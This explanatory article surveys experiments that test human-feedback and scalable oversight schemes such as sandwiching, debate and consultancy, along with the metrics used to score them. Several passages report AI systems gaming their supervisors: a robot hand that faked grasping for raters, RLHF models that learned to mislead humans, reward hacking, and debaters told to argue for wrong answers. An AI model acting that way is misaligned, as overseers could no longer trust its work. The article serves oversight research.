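# Testing human-feedback schemes on models that know more than their supervisors

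## What do these experiments test?

Companies that build large language models have people rate the models' outputs, then train the models to produce more of the kinds that were rated highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. On many subjects the models now know more than their raters, and researchers have proposed several schemes intended to keep human supervision reliable when they do. Experimenters can test these schemes on existing models by giving a model some advantage over its supervisors. A supervisor is the person, or in some experiments the weaker model, whose feedback trains a stronger model or selects among its outputs. The supervisors use a scheme to try to get good work out of the model, and the experimenters check the result against correct answers that the supervisors never saw.

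### Training on human ratings

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number (the reward) for each attempt, and learns to do more of what earned a higher reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not necessarily demonstrate, and that nobody has a good formula for. In one test, they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 900 choices were enough. Making them took less than an hour, while the robot practised for the equivalent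 of 70 hours.

The two figures can differ so much because the person never sees most of the attempts. A reward model rates them instead: a second neural network that learns to predict the person's choices and then supplies the rewards. If r(A) is the total reward the network predicts for clip A, the method assumes

P(person prefers A to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Two clips with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a clip that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to get high scores, the person compares some of the new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

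Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the recipe to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A team of 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked sets of its outputs. A reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on it. The contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. The training also reduced the rate of invented information from 41% to 21% on tasks where the answer had to stick to a text supplied in the prompt, which a conscientious rater can go back to and check.

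When a model rates outputs in place of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one of several stages in current practice. A newer stage uses verifiable rewards, which replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. This removes the problem of the rater's ignorance, but only for tasks where such a check exists. A person or a model still has to judge health advice or a summary of a research field.

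### Approval and correctness

RLHF never requires anyone to compare an output with the truth. The reward model learns what raters approve of. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) therefore lists as a fundamental limitation that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to raters to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do so because they had noticed the trick, which required a better view than the raters had.

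Careless mistakes in the ratings mostly average out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them in their fitting procedure by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time. A misconception that most raters share does not average out, because it looks the same as a preference in the data, and reinforcement learning will then favour outputs that agree with it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that training on approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

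Giving raters more time does not reliably make them catch errors. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured the effect that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. After RLHF, raters approved of a model's answers more often even though the answers were not correct more often, and the raters' error rate rose.

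Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrated the problem in 2021 with health advice. GPT-3 had absorbed far more about symptoms and illnesses than the people one might ask on Reddit or Facebook. But it had been trained to continue text, so it answered questions about illnesses as a random internet user might, without giving the user the better information it probably had. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that GPT-3 had also memorised a great deal of outdated and debunked medicine.

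Suppose a developer now hires lay people to rate the advice. They will reward advice that sounds sensible to them. Where the model has learned something more accurate but less familiar, their ratings may well train it to keep to the familiar version. Cotra wanted to know how to get the model to give its best advice when its trainers understand less about medicine than it does, and how anyone could tell that they had succeeded.

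### Four schemes for helping the supervisor

Methods that address this problem are called scalable oversight. Casper and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues and define it as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth. Bowman and colleagues set a more demanding standard, which is supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable once models reach and pass human-level performance. A supervisor of such models might not know the answer even with unlimited time.

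Researchers proposed the four schemes that matter most here between 2018 and 2020.

- In iterated amplification, a supervisor answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and putting those to copies of the model. The model then learns to imitate the combined answer, which makes it a better helper for the next round.
- In debate, two models argue against each other over a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. The hope is that each side will expose the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed alone.
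- Recursive reward modelling uses models trained on human feedback to help people evaluate the next, more capable model.
- In market making, one model predicts what the supervisor will finally believe, while another earns its reward by producing arguments that shift the prediction.

All four schemes leave the final judgment to someone who knows less than the model, and try to help that person judge better. They also all assume that the problem has some helpful structure, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes as a typical requirement of such methods. For example, the problem might split into parts, or an answer might be easier to check than to produce. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which real tasks have that structure.

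### Sandwiching

The schemes are hard to test because the model must know more than its supervisor, but if it knows more than every human about a question, nobody can grade its answer.

Cotra proposed using tasks on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. She called this sandwiching. The less capable group has to supervise the model, and researchers look for a procedure that lets this group reproduce the experts' judgments. They use the experts' judgments only to score the result.

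She sketched three projects of this kind. In one, expert software engineers provide demonstrations and feedback to train a model that writes short functions for simple puzzles. People who cannot program, or could not solve those puzzles, then try to match that model's performance using only a process they can carry out themselves. In the second, specialists train a model to answer long-form questions in economics or physics, and people who know very little about the subject try to match it. The third involves translation between English and French. Bilingual people set the standard, and people who are fluent in one language but barely know the other, or have only a dictionary for it, try to meet it.

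The experts do quite a lot of work in these projects, but only to provide the standard for judging the results. They may not help the non-experts' attempt, since a method that depends on experts is no use when there are none. In the discussion that followed her proposal, Cotra said she should have stressed this more as a major goal. She also did not want the procedure to rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject. Bowman and colleagues word the rule more strictly and forbid the non-experts from using even existing material written by experts, such as the medical literature in the health case. Read literally, that would seem to rule out Cotra's dictionary too.

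The reference model trained by experts can also be used to distinguish two reasons why a model might give bad answers. It may lack the ability, in which case no supervision scheme will help much. Or it may have the ability and not apply it to what the user wants, which is the failure that sandwiching addresses. Bowman and colleagues call a model capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. They call it misaligned on the task if it is capable in this sense but still performs poorly when someone simply asks.

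On their account, a full research programme would run in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it does the task properly. The experts examine it only after that. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to revise the scheme, then start again. They want a scheme whose inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, across many tasks, without outside correction. The non-experts' confidence therefore matters as well as their accuracy. If they stop early, satisfied with a model that gives bad medical advice, the scheme has failed in the way that would be dangerous with no expert around to catch the error.

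Cotra expected that the non-experts would need some mixture of aids, and her list runs close to the schemes above.

- They could train other models to help them judge, for example by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarising relevant papers. This is roughly the thought behind recursive reward modelling.
- They could break a problem up and spread it over many people, as in amplification.
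- They could get the model to explain itself in simpler terms that connect to things they already understand. Cotra thought that debate might belong here, or else interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.
- The last item is less glamorous: training the human raters, and working out how to separate their good judgments from noise and mistakes.

When Bowman and colleagues took up the proposal in 2022, they described it as untested and noted that debate and market making suit it particularly well. Both schemes sometimes reward a model for arguing as persuasively as it can for a wrong answer, so even a normally helpful model will give the non-experts misleading arguments to contend with. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who lack the expertise to say exactly what software they want or to verify what a model has built, and measures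 how close they come to what expert supervision would achieve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell anticipated the idea, two years before Cotra.

### Why the task has to be fuzzy

Cotra restricted her proposal to "fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks for which no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule gives an adequate training signal. This excludes Go, even though DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human and probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good. A computer can apply the rules of Go to determine who won, and with enough training that signal alone brings out the program's full playing strength, so there is no human judgment to improve. Cotra's rule of thumb was that if a model can reach superhuman performance at a task without any human feedback or demonstrations, the task is probably not fuzzy enough.

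Using human feedback is not enough for a project to qualify fully either. The closest existing work she could point to was a 2020 project by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, who used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than those the posts' own writers had supplied, but the raters could still mostly tell a good summary from a bad one. RLHF breaks down when a model surpasses the people who judge its output, and this model had surpassed only the people who write summaries.

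Bowkis and colleagues draw a slightly different distinction between crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Plenty of fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can correctly identify a picture of a bus, though it is hard to say exactly what makes it one. Supervision is hard when human judgment on a fuzzy task is systematically wrong. Cotra's programming example looks rather crisp by these definitions, since one can run a short function and see whether it solves the puzzle.

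A coding task can still serve as a test, as long as the supervisors cannot run or read the code. Many sandwiching experiments work this way. Experimenters want to score the result reliably, so they tend to choose questions with definite answers, then withhold those answers, and any easy way of finding them, from the supervisors. The experimenters have to impose these limits to make the task fuzzy for the supervisors.

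## How is a knowledge gap created, and how is success measured?

The experimenters need to withhold the answers from the supervisor and find a setting in which a good scheme could succeed and a bad one would visibly fail.

### Four requirements

A sandwiching project needs four things before anyone tests a scheme.

- A trustworthy metric, taken from experts or some other source of ground truth.
- A model that is able to outperform its raters on the task. Experimenters can choose raters who lack some expertise, or restrict what the raters see or how long they may think.
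- Headroom. Simple methods, such as training the model on the raters' scores, must leave it well below the best it could do.
- A plan of attack, meaning a method that the experimenters have some reason to expect will lift the model above the people training it.

Testing a feedback scheme requires a task on which better feedback would substantially improve the model's answers. Suppose lay raters train a model on legal questions, and it then answers 55% correctly. If the same model would reach 90% after training on correct answers, the raters' feedback is limiting its performance, and a better scheme could raise accuracy by up to 35 points. If it would reach only 57%, the model lacks the ability to do much better, and the experiment will show almost nothing about supervision.

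The obvious way to check that a model is capable of a task is to train a copy of it on the ground truth, though this can be expensive. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) includes a case where the model failed this check. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the language model Llama3-8B got only 12.6% right even after training on correct answers, while the weaker model meant to supervise it got 11.6%. With so small a gap, no method of supervision could have shown much benefit. If larger models do no better than smaller ones under the same feedback, lack of ability is an unlikely cause of the poor results.

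The task can also be too easy for the model. Bowman and colleagues concede that scalable oversight techniques are often cumbersome and unnecessary with current systems, because people can get good answers without them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model had nearly mastered its maths dataset before training began. They suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments), which made it worse at the task and left it room to improve.

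Even a sound metric can mislead if experimenters check it too often while developing their methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* repeatedly checked its methods against the correct answers during development. A method tuned this way may owe some of its success to answers that the supervisors were not supposed to have. The paper therefore held out both GPT-4 (its largest model) and about half of its language datasets during development.

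The usual advice is to start with a simple method aimed at the particular problem. This advice doesn't fit well with the goal of testing schemes such as amplification, which are attractive because they might keep working as tasks get harder. A simpler method may well do better on the task at hand but stop working when tasks get a little harder.

### Ways to put the supervisor at a disadvantage

The most natural knowledge gap is one of expertise, and the GPQA benchmark gives some idea of how large it can be. Rein and colleagues had specialists in biology, physics and chemistry write 448 four-option multiple-choice questions that a search engine would not help answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field scored 34%, when guessing would give 25%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over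 half an hour per question. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

That leaves a gap of 31 to 40 points, but a specialist disagreed with the answer key on a quarter of the questions. To address this, a subset called GPQA Diamond keeps only the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the key more trustworthy but exaggerates the gap. The expert checkers have a perfect score on Diamond because any question either of them missed was excluded, so their scores can't be used to estimate how another expert would do.

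Using raters without expertise has a large advantage, because they bring real misconceptions to the experiment, and RLHF tends to train shared misconceptions into a model. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that the public knows little about, and wrote pairs of statements in which the false one fits a common misconception. Someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed, for example, will probably also accept that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research into them. The drawback is that the gap can be no wider than the difference in knowledge between two groups of people. It also narrows from the expert side as models improve. GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when the benchmark came out, and later models score much higher.

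Experimenters can instead hide a text from the supervisor. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same Google DeepMind group, did this with three reading datasets. The arguing models saw an article that the judge did not. They could quote from it, and a tool checked whether each quotation really appeared there. This is a fair imitation of a supervisor who has no time to read the thousand documents a model has read, but a poor imitation of one who would not understand them. Every judge in the study, including the weakest, did best when given the article. A scheme that helps here may therefore only be good at bringing evidence to the judge's attention, which affects how to interpret the hidden-passage experiments on debate.

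Experimenters can also create a gap by limiting raters' time or the amount of text they see. For example, raters might see only short snippets of a long document, or get two minutes for a question that deserves an hour. The hope is that the gap between a hurried person and an unhurried one roughly resembles the gap between an unhurried person and a far more capable model. Scoring is easy, since the experimenters can ask the same sort of people to judge again without the restriction. But the analogy is weak, because GPQA's non-experts had plenty of time and still did badly, and a supervisor of a very capable model would more likely be in their position than in that of someone who just needs more time.

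Models can also have tools or room to reason that the judge lacks. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave a calculator to some of the arguing models but not to their judge. In the 2024 DeepMind experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the arguing models could think privately before they wrote, while the judge by default answered straight away. Researchers can easily switch this kind of advantage on and off, and real models do run code and search the web in ways their users cannot follow. But a calculator for grade-school maths is a very small advantage. Letting the judge reason too does not necessarily shrink the gap. When Kenton and colleagues tried it, judges did no better and often did worse, perhaps because they preferred their own weaker reasoning to the arguments they were given.

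### A weaker model in the supervisor's place

Experiments with people are slow because each question can take a participant tens of minutes, and setting up a study large enough for clear results usually takes weeks. In artificial sandwiching, a weaker model replaces the non-expert, so researchers can try a new version of a scheme in a few hours. They can also use any task that some available model fails at, even if most adults would find it easy.

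The weaker model must still be capable enough to act as the supervisor. Kenton and colleagues used four judges in 2024. On tasks with a hidden article, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after reading a debate than when it answered alone, and on tasks without a hidden article it did worse. They concluded that it was probably too weak to benefit much from the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, so there was no knowledge gap to study on questions where nothing was hidden from the judge.

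The size of the gap between two models depends on the task, but researchers do not always measure it on the task they are studying. Carro and colleagues relied on general leaderboards to establish that their debating model was more capable than the judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had each model solve the problems alone. On programming problems, the two models in each pair differed by about 9 to 13 percentage points. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems and initially did slightly better than the model it was supervising, but that model overtook it after a small amount of training.

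Evidence from Carro and colleagues suggests that weak models may not err in the same way as people. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of most other model judges hardly changed.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the people started close to guessing, while the commercial models started at 84% or more and had very little room to improve. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing half of the model judges to hold a false belief about the subject. That lowered the average to about 50%, but a model told to hold a belief may be playing a role. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with an implanted false belief got 13% right before the debate and 8% after it, which looks more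 like following the instruction than lacking the knowledge.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which also used a weak model in place of the human, lists two further ways this substitution could make a method look better than it is. First, very capable models will probably have learned in great detail how people judge things, so imitating a human supervisor's mistakes will be easy for them. Today's strong models are not as familiar with a small model's mistakes, and may avoid copying them for that reason alone. Second, the strong models had already read a great deal of competent human work on the tasks in question. Drawing out that competence may be easier than drawing out knowledge that no human ever wrote down.

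A more basic difficulty with artificial sandwiching is that the strong model may have no incentive to mislead the weak one. If both are ordinary assistants from the same developer, trained to be helpful and honest, and differ only in ability, the weak model's best policy is to get the answer from the strong one and accept it. The weak model will do very well without overseeing the strong one.

The misalignment therefore has to come from somewhere, and there are a few options.

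- The experimenters can tell a model to argue for a wrong answer. Debate already has this built in, but it is less clear how to do it for schemes without opponents.
- They can corrupt the strong model's output. One suggestion uses chess: a weak player may consult a strong program that recommends a bad move some of the time, or that someone has trained to lose in ways only a good player would notice. This gives precise control over how unreliable the adviser is, but it risks turning oversight into the simpler problem of learning from a noisy source.
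- They can train the strong model to win the weak model's approval, and see whether it learns to exploit the judge's errors. Here the misbehaviour arises from the incentive, as it would in practice. It also costs far more than prompting.

Most experiments so far have taken the first option, but developers train their models to be honest, so a model playing a liar may do it badly. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this may have weakened the dishonest side in their debates. If so, the judges had an easier task than they would with a model that had learned to deceive.

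Some researchers also object that having a small model pick the right option in a debate leaves out an important part of the original proposal. A human supervisor often wants something only the human can specify, such as a certain kind of essay, and the strong model has to find out what that is. Experimenters could reproduce this by giving the small model a private goal and checking whether the large model ends up serving it.

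### Baselines

An accuracy figure means little without a comparison. If a judge gets 75% after a debate, the debate may have helped, done nothing, or confused a judge who would have got 80% alone.

The most basic comparison is direct answering, in which the judge gets the question and the options but no help. When a text is hidden, the judge's direct-answering score without the text is a floor, and the score with it is roughly a ceiling. Carro and colleagues include the comparison in each session by asking the judge for an answer before and after the debate.

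Consultancy gives the judge one adviser, a model that argues for a single answer. In many versions the judge may question it. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose which answer the consultant defends, and it is the correct one exactly half the time. Kenton and colleagues meant this to simulate RLHF at its worst, where the supervisor's feedback cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, an idea they credit to Roger, the consultant argues for whichever answer it chooses.

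The judge's score can depend heavily on whether the consultant chooses which side to defend or is assigned one at random. If the consultant is a model that is right on 90% of questions, a judge who cannot detect errors and believes whatever it argues will score 90% under open consultancy, where the model chooses its side. That judge will score only 50% if a coin toss decides the side.

This is why researchers disagree about which baseline is fair. When a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, a judge who blindly trusts the consultant is right only half the time, so a score above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from something in the arguments. The coin toss also gives consultancy and debate the same starting point, because in a debate one side is always right and the judge cannot simply defer to the expert. But it makes consultancy easy to beat. Sudhir and colleagues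 point out that a win for debate would then show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore chose open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it defends, since nobody would force a real assistant to defend answers it rejects.

Kenton and colleagues ran both kinds of consultancy in 2024. For the open version, they kept only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. Those answers were correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the questions where the judge saw everything, and 71% of those involving images. Judges accepted the consultant's choice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they scored well on the questions the consultant got right and badly on the rest. They also accepted wrong answers more often in the open version than in the assigned one.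 The researchers think this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong on its own are harder than average.

Open consultancy can be defended as an actual method of supervision. If a model is rewarded for convincing the judge, and true claims are easier to defend than false ones, training will push the model towards choosing true claims, whatever its own motives. This argument depends on true claims being easier to defend, but a non-expert might find a smooth argument that the square root of 3 is rational as persuasive as the real proof that it is irrational. Advocates of debate expect this to happen often when non-experts hear only one side.

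### Scoring the judge's verdicts

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge reaches the right answer. When the judge approves or rejects a model's answers, it is the share of verdicts that are right. This measure works well if the judge sees equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as in an assigned debate. But when most of the answers are right, a judge can score highly by approving everything.

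Macro-F1 corrects for this by scoring the judge separately on the correct answers and on the wrong ones. For each group,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

In the F1 score for wrong answers, a hit is a wrong answer the judge rejects, a false alarm is a correct answer the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for wrong and correct answers, so a few wrong answers count as much as many correct ones. Elasky and colleagues use it because the proportion of correct answers varied between their tests and because consultancy inclines judges to agree.

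The Matthews correlation coefficient serves a similar purpose. Write a for the number of correct answers that the judge approves, b for wrong answers approved, c for correct answers rejected and d for wrong answers rejected. Then

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong.

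Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are correct. One judge approves them all without checking. A second judge checks them, and approves 80% of the correct answers and rejects 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Approves everything | Checks, with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Judge accuracy | 90% | 80% |
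| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 (by convention) | 0.41 |

By accuracy, the judge who never looks is the better one. The other two measures reverse the order.

Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation in 2026 because they wanted to track a judge during training. The proportion of correct answers changes as the model learns, which would change the judge's accuracy even if the judge's ability to tell right from wrong stayed the same. They count a falling correlation as reward hacking, in which a model gains reward through errors in the reward signal. The measure also reflects errors in both directions, so it would detect a critic who persuades the judge to reject good work as well as a model that gets bad work approved.

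Both measures treat these two kinds of error alike, though they are probably not equally bad for training. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward that should have been given. A developer might therefore prefer a stricter judge to one with a slightly higher macro-F1.

### Performance gap recovered

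A gain of two percentage points could be trivial or could be most of what was available. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced a measure that takes this into account, the performance gap recovered (PGR). The team first trained a small model on correct answers, to serve as the weak supervisor, and had it label new examples. Then it trained a large model on those labels, errors included. Finally it trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to see how well that model could do with perfect supervision. The measure compares the three scores:

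PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the large model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with perfect supervision. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained with perfect supervision, the PGR is 0.5.

The OpenAI team tried this on 22 language datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on the language tasks, the larger model typically recovered about half the gap. The share rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to give more weight to the larger model's own predictions. Recovery was particularly poor on reward modeling, the task closest to supervising a model by human feedback.

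Researchers now use the same fraction to score scalable oversight schemes, with other numbers in the three places. In the 2026 DeepMind experiment, a model trained on the judge's approval alone reached 72.63% on maths problems at its peak. A model trained through debate reached 74.74%, and one trained on the correct answers reached 77.30%. The gap recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

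The low end of this scale is ordinary training with an AI judge. The original definition uses the supervisor's own performance instead, and the judge in this experiment solved 66.7% of the problems by itself. On that scale, debate would have recovered about 76% of the gap and ordinary training about 56%. Both baselines are valid, but figures from different studies can be compared only after checking what each study counts as zero.

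The fraction also becomes erratic when the gap is small. In the GSM8K example above, where the gap runs from 11.6% to 12.6%, a gain of one percentage point in the trained model's accuracy would move the fraction from 0 to 1. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* treats the fraction as invalid when the supervisor beats the ceiling. This happened with the same pair of models on an ethics dataset, where the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 86.5%.

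### Rewarding truth over deception

All of these measures compare somebody's answers with the truth. Sudhir and colleagues think this is the wrong thing to measure if a scheme is meant to train models, because a model in training learns from the difference between the rewards for different kinds of behaviour. They propose measuring how much better a model does under a scheme when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one.

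They illustrate the problem with an imaginary scheme called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of maths problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time. A judge who trusted it would therefore score over 90%, higher than under nearly any real scheme with a weak judge. But a model trained under OpenTrust would get full reward for any answer, even a wrong one. The judge's high score comes from the model's existing honesty, which the scheme does nothing to preserve.

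To calculate their measure, the agent score difference (ASD), the experimenters run each question twice. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and in the other it argues for a false one. Each time, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the model defended. If these probabilities are p(true) and p(false), then

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

A judge who believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6 gives a difference in log probability of about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add to 1, because they come from separate conversations, and a gullible judge may be convinced both times. OpenTrust gives log 1 − log 1 = 0. The judge in the table who approves 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones gives about 1.39, if those rates are treated as probabilities.

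When two copies of one model debate and speak at the same time, the two runs produce the same transcript. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the measure ranks schemes as the judge's own score would. Judge accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure for that kind of debate, but it is misleading when researchers compare debate with consultancy, where the result depends on how often they assume the consultant will lie.

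The ASD is also meaningful for direct answering. A judge who ignores the model will reward it for agreeing with what the judge already believed, so the ASD reflects how often those beliefs were right. Direct answering is therefore a usable baseline even when the judge lacks information that the model has.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 questions from GSM8K, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithm, which becomes infinite when a probability reaches zero, with a squared-error score. Their formula simplifies to 2 × (p(true) − p(false)), which runs from −2 to 2. The four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and direct answering scored 1.24. Their simplified model of RLHF, in which the judge sees one argument and cannot ask questions, scored 1.23. Consultancy in which the judge can ask questions scored lowest, at 0.28 to 0.37.

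Debate's lead over direct answering is smaller than its lead over consultancy suggests. When the scores are converted back into probabilities, the judge gave the true answer about 81% on average when alone and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. The judge's belief in a truthful consultant averaged less than 20 points higher than its belief in a lying one, and questioning the consultant seems to have made this particular judge easier to manipulate.

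Sudhir and colleagues also estimated whether a scheme will keep rewarding truth as models become more persuasive, which a score for current models does not show. They calculated each model's expected score, assuming that it argues more often for whichever side gets the higher score, and checked whether more successful models had a stronger incentive to be truthful. This was true for debate, but there was no consistent trend for consultancy. The study used only five models and one judge, so it is weak evidence about more persuasive models.

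Pretended deception also affects this measure. The lies come from a model told to defend a wrong answer, and if that model lies badly, p(false) will be too low and the scheme will look better than it is. Sudhir and colleagues add that an average can hide the cases that matter most. A scheme could favour truth on nearly every question and still let through one piece of code with a deliberate security hole, so they suggest that future work also report the worst scores.

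## Can non-experts get reliable answers by questioning a more knowledgeable model?

The simplest way to supervise a more knowledgeable model is to ask it questions. A person reads the model's answers, asks follow-up questions, and decides what to believe, with no second model to dispute the answers. This is in effect open consultancy in which the judge can question the consultant.

### The first demonstration

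Bowman and colleagues tested this in 2022 in a first, deliberately simple sandwiching experiment. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialised knowledge. QuALITY consists of questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had access to the full story.

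The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Five people hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI worked on each set, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could question the assistant however they liked and clear the conversation to start afresh. They also rated their confidence in each answer.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group because both outscored the model without help. One scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. Excluding them preserved the knowledge gap, but the researchers concede that it also made it harder to see cases where the assistant was no help.

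| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people's combined vote, alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked plainly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined vote, with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person using the assistant beat the model's best score by about 10 points on both MMLU and QuALITY, but still scored about 15 points below the experts on MMLU and 17 below on QuALITY. Combining four people's answers, weighted by confidence, narrowed those gaps to 12 and 7.5 points. The expert score for MMLU is only an estimate by the benchmark's creators of how a committee of specialists would do. The expert score for QuALITY comes from people who read without a time limit.

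On the exam questions, participants learned to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer could not sway them early. For example, on a question about which kind of covenant limits the plots in a land sale to single-family houses, a participant cleared the conversation, asked what each kind of covenant was, and only then asked which kind this restriction was. Another technique was to put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and look for inconsistencies. The assistant readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones. For the stories, participants asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

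The assistant raised people's average confidence in their exam answers from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy only from 57% to 75%. The combined vote was more overconfident, reaching the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, with only 81% of those answers right. This is partly because the method for combining votes multiplies the four people's probabilities as if they were independent, although all four had consulted the same assistant. Some participants had also believed plausible false claims because they knew too little to dispute them. On the stories, individual confidence (75%) was close to accuracy (77%).

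The experiment was also easier than real supervision in one respect, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could find out which ways of questioning worked. However, their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

### How much did the questioning contribute?

Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the assistant had helped. But *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed their transcripts and found that, on the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. It also reported that accuracy was highest when the participant asked nothing. Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model and again found that longer conversations were associated with wrong answers.

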